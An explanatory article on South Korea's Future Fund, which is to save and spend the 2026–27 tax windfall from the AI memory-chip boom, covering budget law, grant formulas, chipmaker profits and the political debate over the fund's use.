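# South Korea's Future Fund for the tax windfall from the AI chip boom

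## How South Korea budgets, shares and borrows its tax money

The Future Fund is a new South Korean state fund that will hold and spend part of the extra tax revenue from the AI chip boom. Some English-language outlets call it the Future Response Fund, a literal translation of its Korean name (미래대응기금). South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, approved it on 2 December 2026. The fund should start in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won (about $151 billion), according to The Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026).

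That is roughly a quarter of the state's total planned spending of 825 trillion won for 2027 (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026).

### The general account, the funds and the two ministries

Most South Korean taxes go into the general account, the state's main budget. It pays for services such as defence, public safety and social welfare, according to the Ministry of Economy and Finance's introduction to the public finances. The government also has special accounts, which tie particular revenues to particular purposes, and funds. In December 2013 the central government had one general account, 18 special accounts and 64 funds. Those counts are old, but the basic structure is the same today.

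A fund is money that the state keeps apart from the budget for a stated purpose, and each fund needs its own law. The Assembly passed the Future Fund's law on the same day as the budget, according to 송 (2026) in *미래대응기금법 국회 본회의 통과...자체 변경 범위 축소·국채 상환 근거 마련*, a report for the news agency Newspim. Most permission to spend from the general account lapses on 31 December, but a fund can hold money for years, so it suits a government that wants to save a windfall.

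The government can also change spending more freely in a fund than in the general account. In the general account, a ministry can move money between the small items of a programme if the budget ministry agrees, but between main items only if the Assembly has consented beforehand. In a fund, the government can change spending on a main item by as much as 20 to 30 percent, depending on the fund, without bringing a revised plan to the Assembly, according to *Government Launches 100 Trillion Won 'Future Response Fund'*, an article on the business news site 비즈한국. The parties settled on 20 percent for the Future Fund, so officials can raise or cut a 1 trillion won item by up to 200 billion won without a vote.

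This leeway remains from a much looser system. Until 2002 ministries ran their funds on their own responsibility, and the budget office did little more than collect the funds' plans and forward them to the Assembly. A reform that year required the plans to go through cabinet, the president and a proper parliamentary review. *기금관리기본법 개정에 따른 기금제도 개혁 추진*, a notice from the budget office of the day (기획예산처), explains that ministries would stay free to alter detailed items and could change main items by up to 30% after consulting the budget office. The stated aim was to keep the funds flexible without letting officials rewrite at will what the Assembly had voted.

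Until 2026 a single ministry handled both taxes and spending, but President Lee Jae-myung's government split it in two. The Ministry of Planning and Budget draws up and manages the budget, and it will run the Future Fund. It revived the English name of a ministry that existed from 1999 to 2008 and issued the 2002 notice. The Ministry of Economy and Finance, which kept the undivided ministry's English name, is responsible for economic and tax policy. 비즈한국 links the split to faster growth in spending, arguing that the old ministry had kept taxes and spending in balance. But the article's comparison of public debt covers 2020 to 2024, before the split, so it cannot support that link.

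### The budget year

The fiscal year is the calendar year. The government sends its budget bill to the Assembly in early September, along with the spending plans of the funds. Committees review both in the autumn. The Assembly can cut items but needs the government's consent to increase or add them, so it always bargains with the ministries over the final version.

The Constitution requires the Assembly to decide on the budget at least thirty days before the new year begins, which makes 2 December the deadline, but the Assembly usually misses it. Since 2014, the budget has gone to the floor automatically at the start of December even if the committees have not finished. The 2026 vote was still only the fourth since then to come on time (이, 2026, *825조 규모 내년도 예산안, 국회 본회의 통과…역대 최대 순증*). The budget passed by 181 votes to 34, with 36 abstentions (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당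 '밀실 심사'*).

Missing the 2 December budget deadline has little effect on the government, but having no budget by 1 January would sharply limit its spending. It could then spend only along the lines of the previous year's budget, and only to keep public bodies running, meet obligations imposed by law and continue projects the Assembly has already approved. A new fund would presumably fit none of these categories.

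### Tax beyond the forecast

A budget sets a legal limit on spending but only forecasts revenue. If companies earn more than the government expected, the tax offices still collect all the tax they owe. Revenue beyond the forecast is called above-budget revenue.

South Korean officials distinguish above-budget revenue from above-trend revenue, which is domestic tax revenue that they forecast to exceed its ten-year growth trend. Jun (2026) describes both in *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund*. Both feed the fund, but above-trend revenue is its main source. English-language reports often blur the two because they use "excess", "surplus", "additional" and "windfall". A year can easily have one without the other. For example, a boom that the government forecasts perfectly brings plenty of above-trend revenue but no above-budget revenue. If a slump is milder than the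 government expected, revenue can exceed the budget while staying below the trend.

Even when revenue exceeds the budget, ministries cannot spend more than the limits the Assembly set in December. To raise those limits, the government must propose a supplementary budget, which changes the current year's budget and needs the Assembly's approval. The National Finance Act, the main law on the state's finances, reserves supplementary budgets for occasions such as war, a large disaster, a recession or mass unemployment, though governments have interpreted the list broadly.

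The National Finance Act lets the government use some above-budget revenue without a supplementary budget. It can use such revenue that it expects during the year to repay bonds sold in the same year to cover a gap in the general account. Each budget also contains contingency money, which the Assembly approves as a lump sum and the government spends as needs arise. That sum does not grow with tax revenue, however, and amendments of February 2026 tightened the conditions for using it. The need must be unpredictable, urgent and unavoidable, and the government must be able to carry out the spending. It must also explain to the Assembly how each use meets these tests. The Asia Business Daily's *National Finance Act Passage Strengthens 'National Assembly Control Over Finances'* covers an analysis of the amendments by the National Assembly Budget Office, parliament's fiscal analysts. Above-budget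 revenue is a forecasting error, and on the revenue side the amendments mainly aim to make tax forecasts more reliable.

The year-end surplus is the money the state has neither spent nor committed by 31 December. *Last Year's Global Surplus of 9.4 Trillion Won*, in The Asia Business Daily, gives the figures for 2020 ("global surplus" is a literal translation of the Korean term). Tax revenue that year was 5.5 trillion won above the budget. After ministries carried 2.3 trillion won over into 2021, the state had 9.4 trillion won left, with 5.7 trillion in the general account and most of the rest in the special accounts. The surplus for 2019 was 2.1 trillion won.

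The government cannot do as it likes with the general account's part of such a surplus. Article 90 of the National Finance Act lays down an order:

1. The state pays schools and local governments what it still owes them under the two grants described below.
2. It pays into a fund that retires the debts of past financial rescues.
3. It can then use money that remains for a supplementary budget.

Unexpected tax revenue from one year can pay for new spending in the next, but only after others have received their share and another vote has approved the spending.

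### The two grants

The largest of those shares go to schools and local governments as grants. Both grants depend on revenue from domestic taxes, which are national taxes such as income, corporate and value-added tax, excluding customs duties and certain earmarked taxes. Higher chip profits therefore raise both grants, because chipmakers pay more corporate tax.

The education grant equals 20.79 percent of domestic taxes. The Ministry of Education passes it to the provincial education offices, which run the schools. Education Profiles' *Financing for equity in primary and secondary education* says these transfers cover most of the pay of teachers and school staff, most other education expenses, and the upkeep of schools. The Asia Business Daily's *Removing Education Finance Barriers After 50 Years* explains that the offices get this money on top of revenue from a separate education tax and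 can spend it only on kindergartens and on elementary, middle and high schools, not on universities.

In the 2026 budget, the education grant came to 71.6 trillion won, or about $54 billion. The Asia Business Daily calculated that this was some 18.5 percent of the state's mandatory spending, the 388 trillion won that existing law obliges it to pay. The automatic link dates from 1972. According to the newspaper editorial *Change the outdated subsidy system*, the percentage began at 11.8, and later increases took it to 20.79.

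The local government grant works the same way, at 19.24 percent. It is meant to give local governments the money they need to run their administration. Jo In-cheol, a Democratic Party member of the Assembly, proposed a bill to raise the rate by five percentage points, to 24.24 percent. Jo expected this to bring local governments about 16 trillion won more, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Assemblyman Jo In-cheol Proposes Amendment to Increase Local Allocation Tax Rate*. By that estimate, each point was worth about 3.2 trillion won, which would put the whole grant at a little over 60 trillion won.

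Suppose now that a chipmaker pays an extra 100 won in corporate tax. Both percentages apply to the full 100 won, so they simply add up:

| | Won |
|---|---|
| Extra domestic tax | 100.00 |
| Education grant (20.79 percent) | −20.79 |
| Local government grant (19.24 percent) | −19.24 |
| Left for the central government | 59.97 |

Of an extra 10 trillion won in tax revenue, about 4 trillion goes to schools and local governments and about 6 trillion stays with the central government. This split is automatic and doesn't depend on whether schools or towns need more money that year. Only the timing varies. If the government raises its revenue forecast in a supplementary budget, the grants to schools and local governments can rise in the same year. Otherwise they receive the money after the year-end settlement.

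When domestic taxes fall 100 won short, the grants also shrink automatically, by 40 won, even though the number of pupils and their teachers' salaries have not changed. Schools and local governments therefore get more or less money depending on how the chip industry does, though they have no say in tax policy. The Future Fund plan came with changes to both formulas, including an end to the fixed education share.

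### Bonds and the Public Capital Management Fund

When taxes do not cover the general account's spending, the state borrows, mostly through the Public Capital Management Fund. The state sells treasury bonds to investors and puts the proceeds into this fund, which lends them to the general account. The general account pays interest to the fund, which uses that money to pay the bondholders.

The Public Capital Management Fund also takes deposits from other state funds with cash to spare. It pays them interest and lends the money to accounts that are short. If one fund deposits 1 trillion won, the state can sell 1 trillion won less in bonds. The general account still owes the money with interest, but it owes it to another part of the state, and the official national debt figure excludes debts between parts of the central government. A state fund with large savings can therefore hold down borrowing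 from the public even if it never pays off any bonds.

The finance ministry's own budget for 2024, before the ministry was split, rose by 21.2 percent to 32.5 trillion won, while the state's total budget grew by only 2.8 percent. The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Economy and Finance Budget Increases 21% to 32 Trillion* attributed the rise to interest on treasury bonds and on money used from the Public Capital Management Fund. The budget also had to cover interest on short-term loans from the Bank of Korea, the central bank. Sung Tae-yoon, an economist at Yonsei University, told the newspaper that it was hard to call such borrowing wrong when tax revenue falls short, but that it was not a desirable direction and the Assembly should ultimately review it.

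South Korea's public debt grew faster than its economy between 2020 and 2024, rising by 5.0 percentage points of GDP. Of the 32 members of the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, with comparable figures, it was one of only seven whose debt ratio rose, 비즈한국 reported. Greece, which started with a much higher ratio, cut its own by 55.1 points. Countries whose debt jumped in the pandemic year of 2020 look better in this comparison, so it is a poor guide to how much debt South Korea can carry. It does show that the country entered the chip boom with a higher debt ratio than in 2020.

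## How chip profits turned a tax shortfall into a windfall, 2023 to mid-2026

South Korea collected 395.9 trillion won in national taxes in 2022, a record at the time. Then the market for memory chips slumped. In the third quarter of 2023 Samsung Electronics, the world's largest memory chipmaker, made an operating profit of only 2.43 trillion won, according to Hwang in *Samsung flags Q3 earnings shock; chip head apologizes for weak results*. That September the government expected the year's taxes to fall about 59 trillion won short of the budget forecast. The estimate covered all national taxes, so it does not measure the effect of the chip slump alone.

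To cover the shortfall, the government turned to the exchange equalization fund, which buys and sells dollars to steady the won, rather than propose a supplementary budget. The Asia Business Daily's *'Oepyeong Fund' Becomes Savior for Historic Tax Revenue Shortfall* explains that the currency fund had raised much of its money from the Public Capital Management Fund, which also lends to the general account. If the currency fund repaid some of that money early, the Public Capital Management Fund could pass it on to the general account. The currency fund had grown from about 86 trillion won in 2008 to 269.4 trillion in 2022, and officials argued that it could spare the money. They had also secured room to raise up to 18 trillion won for it in 2024 by selling short-term bonds. Critics replied that the fund existed to calm currency markets and that draining it would weaken the country's defences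 against swings in the won.

Revenue was still only 373.9 trillion won in 2025, 22 trillion below the 2022 peak. What changed in 2026 was the price of memory.

### Why AI data centres need so much memory

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. A processor can hold only a small share of them on the chip itself, so it fetches the rest from separate memory chips. A language model typically goes through its weights again for every word or piece of a word it writes.

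If a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 5,000 gigabytes a second, the processor can read the weights at most 50 times a second. This limits it to writing about 50 pieces of text a second for a single user, however fast it calculates. Operators can serve many users with each reading, but each user's conversation also takes up memory, and long documents take up a lot.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) eases the bottleneck. It is a stack of DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right next to the processor with far more connections than a normal memory module has. Data centres also need conventional DRAM for their servers and solid-state drives for long-term storage. SK hynix, the other big South Korean memory maker, sold more of all three products in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam,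 2026).

Supply has not kept up with demand, which SK hynix blames on the growing technical difficulty of the chips and the time it takes to build plants. The company expects the shortage to last until 2030. *SK하이닉스, 분기 매출 첫 100조 돌파…영업익 83조원 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026), a report for the news site iNews24, lists higher memory prices first among the reasons for the company's results.

### The profits

Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026. Chips brought in 106.5 trillion of that, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Samsung's phones, televisions and other businesses together earned less than 1 trillion won. The same quarter of earlier years shows how abrupt the change was:

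| Third quarter | Samsung's operating profit (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.4 |
| 2024 (preliminary) | 9.1 |
| 2025 (implied by the 2026 growth rate) | 12.2 |
| 2026 | 107.4 |

The 2024 figure was low enough for the head of Samsung's chip business to apologise for it.

SK hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 percent. Its revenue had grown by 328 percent in a year and its operating profit by 632 percent. At these rates, revenue rose by about 80 trillion won and profit by about 72 trillion, so about 90 won of every additional 100 won in sales became profit. A memory plant costs much the same to run whether chip prices are high or low, so when prices fall, most of the lost revenue comes out of profit, and the tax on that profit falls too.

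Long-term contracts may soften the next fall. SK hynix has signed agreements with 14 major customers that cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. In *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business*, Hsiao (2026) sees the industry's boom-and-bust pattern giving way, for now, to something steadier. But the protection is partial, because contract prices can still move within an agreed range and a large part of the capacity is not under contract.

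### From profit to tax revenue

Corporate tax is the most direct route from these profits to the treasury, but it is slow. According to 이 (2026), *올해 초과세수 '50조원+α'⋯미래대응기금 얼마나 될까?*, another iNews24 report, companies in the large business groups make an interim payment based on provisional accounts for the first half of the year. They file the accounts at the end of August and pay the tax in instalments through September. They settle the rest the following spring, after closing the year's books.

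The tax on profits from the second half of 2026 therefore arrives in 2027. Suppose a company owes 10 won of tax on each half of 2025, and 50 won on each half of 2026 and 2027:

| Year of payment | On the second half of the previous year | On the first half of the same year | Total (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 2027 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Even if the company's profits stopped growing at the start of 2026, its tax payments would rise by another two-thirds in 2027. The actual increase should be larger, because profits kept growing during 2026. SK hynix earned 38 percent more in the third quarter than in the second. The newspaper Segye Ilbo put the government's forecast of national tax revenue for 2027 at nearly 50 percent above the original 2026 budget.

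In a slump, the same delay keeps tax receipts high after profits fall. If the tax on the company's profits fell back to 10 won per half-year from January 2028, it would still pay 60 won in 2028, and only 20 won in 2029. A government that tracks the chip industry through tax receipts will notice a downturn late.

Operating profit is also only a rough guide to how much tax a company will owe. SK hynix's third-quarter net profit was 39.8 trillion won, less than half its operating profit, and taxable income can differ from both.

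Other taxes respond sooner. Chip companies pay large bonuses, on which employees owe income tax. In October SK hynix's board approved buying back 20 trillion won of the company's shares and set aside half of them to pay staff. The state also taxes share sales, whether or not the seller makes a profit. In the first half of 2026 Samsung's shares rose more than 170 percent and SK hynix's more than 300 percent, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *South Korea to use AI tax windfall to fund public projects*. Heavy trading raised revenue from the securities transaction tax and a special rural tax linked to turnover on the main stock exchange.

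These quicker taxes produced most of the early windfall in 2026. From January to July the state collected 274 trillion won, 41.4 trillion more than in the same months of 2025. Corporate tax accounted for only 4.4 trillion of the increase, and the interim payments on first-half profits had not yet arrived. Income tax rose with bonuses and property sales, and value-added tax rose with consumer spending and imports. Some of the increase in other taxes still came from the chip boom, through pay and share prices.

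By December, those payments were in, and Kwon Chil-seung, policy chief of the ruling Democratic Party, said two major conglomerates were driving much of the growth in tax revenue. *Chip boom, shrinking incomes* (Kim Bo-kyoung, 2026) reports the remark, which didn't include a figure for their share. Samsung and SK hynix together made 190.7 trillion won in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about half of what the state collected in national taxes in all of 2025.

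### The forecasts of spring 2026

The government first revised its tax revenue forecast for the year in the supplementary budget that the Assembly passed on 10 April 2026. The new forecast was 415.4 trillion won, 11 percent more than the government had collected in 2025, but within two months it looked too low.

In the Busan Ilbo newspaper article *반도체·증시 훈풍에 올해 초과세수 15조 전망…‘기금·펀드’ 등 미래투자 새판 짠다*, 송 (2026) projected full-year tax revenue in two ways from the 164.1 trillion won the state collected in the first four months. That was 15.4 percent more than a year earlier, and the same growth for the rest of the year would bring the annual total to 431.5 trillion. Over the previous five years, the state had collected an average of 38.6 percent of its annual revenue by the end of April, which would imply a total of 425.1 trillion.

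| | National tax revenue (trillion won) |
|---|---|
| 2022, collected | 395.9 |
| 2025, collected | 373.9 |
| 2026, April supplementary budget | 415.4 |
| 2026, June projection from the seasonal pattern | 425.1 |
| 2026, June projection from the growth rate | 431.5 |

Above-budget revenue would therefore be between 10 and 16 trillion won, and some forecasters thought it could approach 20 trillion. Both methods assumed that the rest of the year would resemble the past, so neither could account for an interim corporate tax payment many times the usual size. By late September the finance ministry expected more than 50 trillion.

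The politicians who argued over the windfall in May and June were therefore thinking of a much smaller sum than the Future Fund will receive.

### A dividend for citizens

On 12 May, Kim Yong-beom, President Lee's policy chief, proposed a "citizen dividend" on Facebook. He argued that no single company had produced the gains from AI infrastructure and that part of them should go back to all citizens (Newsis, *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend*, 2026).

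It was not clear at first where the money would come from. The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1 percent that day. It recovered part of the loss after Kim explained that he meant tax revenue beyond expectations, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). The timing of the recovery suggests that the post played some part in the fall, but a direct causal link is difficult to draw, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Was Kim Yongbeom’s “AI National Dividend” the Cause of the KOSPI Plunge?* The opposition accused Kim of wanting to claw back company profits. The presidential office called the post a personal opinion unrelated to its internal discussions.

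At a forum of senior journalists on 24 June, Kim again called for a public debate on how to use the extra revenue. Yi (2026), in *Jeolla region eyed for new semiconductor cluster*, reports his argument that AI can make a country richer without benefiting all its citizens equally.

Around the time of the December budget vote, Kim Min-seok, the Democratic Party's chairman, revived the idea in a new form, suggesting a "K-Bonus" from the chip windfall. The case for it had become stronger in one respect, because real household income fell by 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter while the chipmakers broke records. The opposition People Power Party called the plan a bid for votes and warned of inflation, as the central bank had just raised interest rates for the third time in six months.

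A cash bonus from the Future Fund would need a supplementary budget, because it would be a new programme. Rhie Sang-min of the Fiscal Reform Institute told Kim Bo-kyoung that the government's 20 percent leeway over the fund's spending applies only to programmes already in the fund's spending plan. Some analysts thought the government could use this leeway to pay a bonus without asking the Assembly. The leeway would free about 7.8 trillion won in 2027, or some 150,000 won ($113) per person. As of 6 December the government had not proposed a supplementary budget.

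### Koo's sovereign wealth fund

The finance ministry wanted to invest the money. It had told the president in December 2025 that it planned a sovereign wealth fund, and in January 2026 it outlined initial capital of 20 trillion won, Busan Ilbo reported. South Korea already had one such fund, the Korea Investment Corporation, which invests foreign-exchange reserves abroad. The new fund would instead buy stakes in promising companies in strategic industries, following the model of Singapore's state investor, Temasek.

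The first plan involved hardly any cash. The state would hand over shares it already owned, including stakes in state banks and shares that heirs had given it in place of inheritance tax. A fund with such assets has to sell them, borrow against them or wait for dividends before it can invest in anything else.

On 30 May Koo Yun-cheol, then the finance minister, said that a substantial share of the windfall would go into the fund, according to Korea Economic Daily's *Koo Yoon-cheol Says Much of Semiconductor Tax Windfall Will Go to Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The money would raise the fund's starting capital to nearly 30 trillion won. Koo wanted to turn chip revenue into an asset for future generations and a buffer for the economy, and he promised to leave the investing to professionals. The fund was to start in the second half of 2026.

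Koo's plan needed nearly 10 trillion won for the fund, which would have used up most of the above-budget revenue the central government could expect to keep. Schools and local governments receive about 40 percent of any extra domestic tax, so above-budget revenue of 15 to 20 trillion won would leave the central government roughly 9 to 12 trillion.

But Koo's ministry did not control the budget. Park Hong-keun, the minister of planning and budget, also gave an interview on 30 May, and in it he promised to "invest properly" while the revenue lasted and to spend where necessary. By mid-June, after remarks by President Lee, a separate Future Fund had become a leading option, according to the same Busan Ilbo article. Officials were also considering the sovereign wealth fund, economic stimulus and debt reduction.

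The government kept its plan for a sovereign wealth fund, but without the large injection of cash. On 31 July it moved the fund's launch to 2027 and put its capital at 20 trillion won (Lee, 2026, *Korea to launch $13.9 bil. sovereign wealth fund for strategic industries*). The target industries included AI, chips, robotics, defence and biotechnology. The official figure was "20 trillion won plus", and the fund could also invest in foreign companies that matter to South Korea's supply chains (이, 2026, *‘20조원+α’ 규모 한국판 국부펀드 2027년 출범*).

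In September, 이데일리's *韓 전략형 국부펀드, 내년 현금성 투자 '1조원' 규모로 운용* (2026) reported that the fund would have only about 1 trillion won in cash to invest in 2027, its first year, from a direct government contribution and the dividends of public institutions. Even if all of that came from the chip windfall, it would be about a tenth of the cash Koo had wanted to add.

Later that month, *South Korea set to enhance KIC's role in strengthening AI development* (Lee, 2026) reported that the government had also decided to place the new fund within the Korea Investment Corporation (KIC) and widen the corporation's mandate. In June, Busan Ilbo had urged the government to keep the two separate and shield the new fund from political pressure. The Future Fund is about ten times the size of the planned sovereign wealth fund.

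## The July 2026 announcement

The presidential office announced the Future Fund on 5 July 2026, almost four weeks before the government postponed its smaller sovereign wealth fund. Kang Hoon-sik, President Lee's chief of staff, presented the plan to leaders of the ruling Democratic Party at the prime minister's residence in Seoul. He said that South Korea must not spend the chip money "carelessly" and that the money should instead become a "source of investment for future generations" (Yi, 2026, *Government eyes new fund to invest tax windfall from AI-driven chip boom*).

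Kang wanted the fund to support three industrial megaprojects the government had announced the week before. It would also address "K-shaped polarization", in which some industries and households get richer while others fall behind. People in their 20s and 30s would get help with housing, start-ups and jobs.

*Cheong Wa Dae Says Future Response Fund Will Be Created* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the Democratic Party agreed at the meeting to push for the fund. A state fund needs a law, and two days later Ryu Deok-hyeon, the president's senior secretary for fiscal planning, said on the YouTube programme of Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office, that the government would seek special legislation. The government was to work out the fund's size and how it would operate with the 2027 budget proposal at the end of August.

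Ryu could not yet say how much extra tax 2026 would bring, only that it would be somewhat more than the government had assumed in the spring. The government had decided what the money was for before it knew the amount or had a bill.

### The three megaprojects

The government and the country's largest companies had presented the megaprojects on 29 June. They cover semiconductors, AI data centres and physical AI, which means AI that controls robots and other machines. The presidential office put the total cost at 1,558 trillion won (about $1 trillion at the exchange rate of the time), according to Theresia (2026), in *Mega-project plan envisions Korea as 'super-gap' industrial power*. That is more than twice the state's budget for 2026, but nearly all of it is company money. Bae (2026), in *South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions*, lists the main items:

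| Item | Site | Trillion won | Main investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four memory chip plants | Southwest, probably in and around Gwangju | 800 | Samsung and SK hynix |
| Plants for high-bandwidth memory | Chungcheong, south of the capital region | 81 | Chip companies |
| AI data centres, first phase | Several regions outside greater Seoul | 550 | SK, GS and Naver |
| Next-generation chips | No single site | More than 30, over 15 years | The state |

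These items add up to about 1,461 trillion won. The remaining 97 trillion won or so presumably includes physical AI, for which the government wants a robot factory and a cluster of parts makers at Saemangeum, on the coast of North Jeolla Province. Hyundai Motor Group and other companies would provide the first investment. The government also wants to deploy more than 1,000 industrial robots a year and make South Korea the world leader in physical AI by 2030.

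이데일리's *반도체·AI에 1350조 쏟는다…정부, 첨단산업 메가프로젝트 시동* (2026) gave another total, 1,350 trillion won, which counts only the southwestern chip plants and the data centres. In mid-July the industry ministry gave a figure of 957 trillion won for private investment, which is too small to include both the plants and the data centres.

The largest item is also less firm than it looks. Samsung and SK hynix each plan to spend 400 trillion won in the southwest. Samsung called Gwangju its leading candidate, while SK hynix named no town and will proceed in stages, depending on market demand and board approval, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Key facts on South Korea’s three chip and AI ‘mega projects’* (2026). Both companies are still building in the capital region. SK hynix wants to finish its fourth plant at Yongin by 2033, 12 years earlier than planned.

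The state's 30 trillion won for next-generation chips comes to about 2 trillion a year. The state's bigger task is to supply what the plants and data centres need to run. The climate and energy minister, Kim Sung-whan, promised 6.3 gigawatts of electricity and 650,000 tons of water (presumably per day) for the southwestern chip plants, and more than 8 gigawatts for data centres elsewhere. The combined electricity, more than 14 gigawatts, is about what ten of the country's newest nuclear reactors produce. The government also promised faster permits, transport links and new towns with housing, schools and hospitals, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't unveils power, infrastructure plans to back megaprojects* (2026).

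If the Future Fund pays for part of this, taxes on the profits of Samsung and SK hynix will help supply power and water to their next plants. That would tie the fund closely to a single industry. In a chip slump, its income would fall, and the companies could delay plants for which the state had already built power lines and reservoirs.

### From "excess" to "additional" revenue

Until July, officials usually called the windfall *chogwa sesu* (초과세수), or "excess" tax revenue. When they announced the fund, they switched to *chuga sesu* (추가세수), "additional" tax revenue. The newspaper Segye Ilbo reported on 6 July that officials changed the term because "excess" refers to above-budget revenue, which did not fit the unusually large increase in tax revenue they expected in the coming years.

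The difference depends on what the budget forecasts. Suppose the long-term trend points to 400 trillion won of tax in 2027, and the state actually collects 500 trillion:

- If the 2027 budget forecasts 400 trillion, the other 100 trillion is above-budget revenue. The government has to propose a supplementary budget during the year, or wait for the year-end surplus and pay the other claims on it first.
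- If the budget forecasts 500 trillion, there is no above-budget revenue. The same 100 trillion is above-trend revenue, and the ordinary budget can assign it to the fund from the start of the year.

The plan therefore changed along with the wording. In May and June, politicians had argued over perhaps 10 to 20 trillion won of unexpected tax revenue in 2026. The government now intended to forecast a much larger windfall for 2027 and build it into that year's budget. This avoided a supplementary budget, but the Assembly still had to approve the 2027 budget and the law for the fund.

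Planning with the windfall also has a drawback. If the state forecasts 500 trillion won, assigns 100 trillion to the fund and then collects only 450 trillion, it is 50 trillion short. It must then pay less into the fund, cut other spending or borrow. Under the old approach, the government would have collected the money before deciding how to use it.

Officials did not use the new term consistently at first. In Financial News' English report of 7 July, Ryu spoke of "additional" revenue in 2026, meaning revenue above the supplementary budget. In August, a magazine that the economic ministries edit jointly still described the fund as a place to save "excess" revenue (KDI, a state-funded economic research institute, *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략*, 2026).

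이 reported that by September the government counted 162.3 trillion won of above-trend revenue for 2027 and, separately, expected at least 50 trillion won of above-budget revenue in 2026. It had not yet decided whether all of the 50 trillion would go into the fund.

### The fiscal strategy meeting of 13 July

Park Hong-keun, the planning and budget minister, told the National Fiscal Strategy Meeting on 13 July that national tax revenue in 2027 would exceed 500 trillion won (about $325 billion at the exchange rate of the time). The president, ministers and ruling-party leaders use the meeting to discuss the direction of the coming budget. The earlier forecast for 2027, 412 trillion won, was out of date, as it was lower than the 415.4 trillion that the government had expected for 2026 since April.

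The revision added at least 88 trillion won. If all of that came from domestic taxes, schools and local governments would receive about 35 trillion under the existing grant formulas, and the central government would keep about 53 trillion. A fund of 200 trillion won was hard to imagine on these figures. It later became possible because the forecast rose again, the government measured the extra revenue against the long-term trend rather than the previous forecast, and it proposed changing the grants.

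Park also gave the first outline of how money would enter the fund. The government would set aside the part of the revenue increase "that exceeds long-term trends" (Seo, 2026, *Park Hong-keun*). Kang had presented the fund mainly as a way to invest, and Park added the aim of evening out swings in tax revenue. These aims can conflict, because a fund that has committed its money to long projects has less available when revenue falls.

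The government planned to spend part of the increase and to raise spending outside the fund as well. Park announced total spending of more than 800 trillion won for 2027, over 10 percent above the original 2026 budget. Cuts to existing programmes, estimated by the government at 50 trillion won, would cover some of the new spending.

President Lee named four areas for the fund: future industries, young people, the regions and education. Kang had not listed education among the fund's purposes on 5 July, but Ryu mentioned it two days later. Inequality, which Kang had listed, was not one of the four. Lee instead promised a stronger safety net for people in irregular jobs, a group he expects to grow because of AI, and support for young people from their first job to housing and savings (Financial News' *President Lee* (2026)). The four areas later became the fund's programme accounts.

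Kim Jung-kwan, the industry minister, used the meeting to press ahead with the megaprojects. He said the government was finalising a site at Gwangju's military airport and would pass a "Mega-Zone Act" by the end of the year, giving companies that invest in chips tax incentives and the most generous exemptions from regulation. His ministry put government support for the industry at 152 trillion won in China, 85 trillion in Japan and 80 trillion in the United States, according to Financial News' *Top-Level Regulatory Exceptions for Semiconductor Mega-Zones* (2026). South Korea's 30 trillion won looks small beside these sums, but such comparisons depend heavily on the years and kinds of support included.

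### First reactions

Before the fund was named, conservative lawmakers criticized the megaprojects, arguing that companies, not the government, should decide where to build factories. They doubted that the southwest had enough power, water, skilled workers and suppliers for advanced chip production. Kang replied that the government wanted to give companies the infrastructure they needed to invest at home rather than abroad.

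Party politics intensified the dispute, because the southwestern region of Honam is the Democratic Party's traditional stronghold. In the southeastern port city of Busan, *3대 메가 프로젝트는 ‘호남 밀어주기?’* (송, 2026) asked whether the projects were a favour to Honam and called the southeast's share an "empty shell". Four days later, on 3 July, the finance ministry presented plans for 312 trillion won of private investment in Yeongnam, the wider southeastern region, in industries including chips, data centres and aerospace (손 (2026), in *정부, 영남권에 312조원 투자…반도체·AI데이터센터·피지컬AI 육성*).

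Industry experts shared some of the lawmakers' practical doubts, warning that shortages of skilled workers and gaps in infrastructure could slow the move to the regions (Lee (2026), *Labor, infrastructure remain hurdles for Korea's AI megaprojects*). An expert in 정 (2026), *경부선→웨스트윙 '3대 메가 프로젝트'…안착하려면*, warned that the new clusters could become "predatory", a means of taking back companies' excess profits. On this view, the government might be pushing companies into investments they would not otherwise make. The conditions SK hynix attached to its plan suggest that the company kept some freedom to refuse.

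Investors had more reason to be pleased. The brokerage Yuanta Securities expected the projects to spread AI investment from chips to power equipment and robotics, and to benefit South Korean manufacturing overall, according to Park (2026), in *Government Launches AI Mega-Project… “Expanding Beyond Semiconductors to Power and Robotics”*. The forecast concerned company spending, and Yuanta made it on 30 June, five days before Kang announced the fund.

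The first criticism of the fund itself concerned the national debt. BizHanKook's *‘Surplus Tax Revenue’ or ‘Additional Tax Revenue’?* reports the complaint that Lee was handing out the windfall just as debt repayable only from future taxes was about to pass 1,000 trillion won for the first time.

Financial News' *Establish a Future Fund with Extra Tax Revenue, and Improve Fiscal Health* (2026), an editorial of 13 July, supported the fund but argued that some of the money should go towards reducing debt. It accepted that power grids and water supply are the state's job. Its main concern was that ministries could get money for almost any project by labelling it "future" or "regional". It therefore called for strict rules to exclude cash handouts, local vote-winning projects and routine spending that is hard to stop once begun. The concern was reasonable, since most government programmes have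 some connection to industry, young people, the regions or education.

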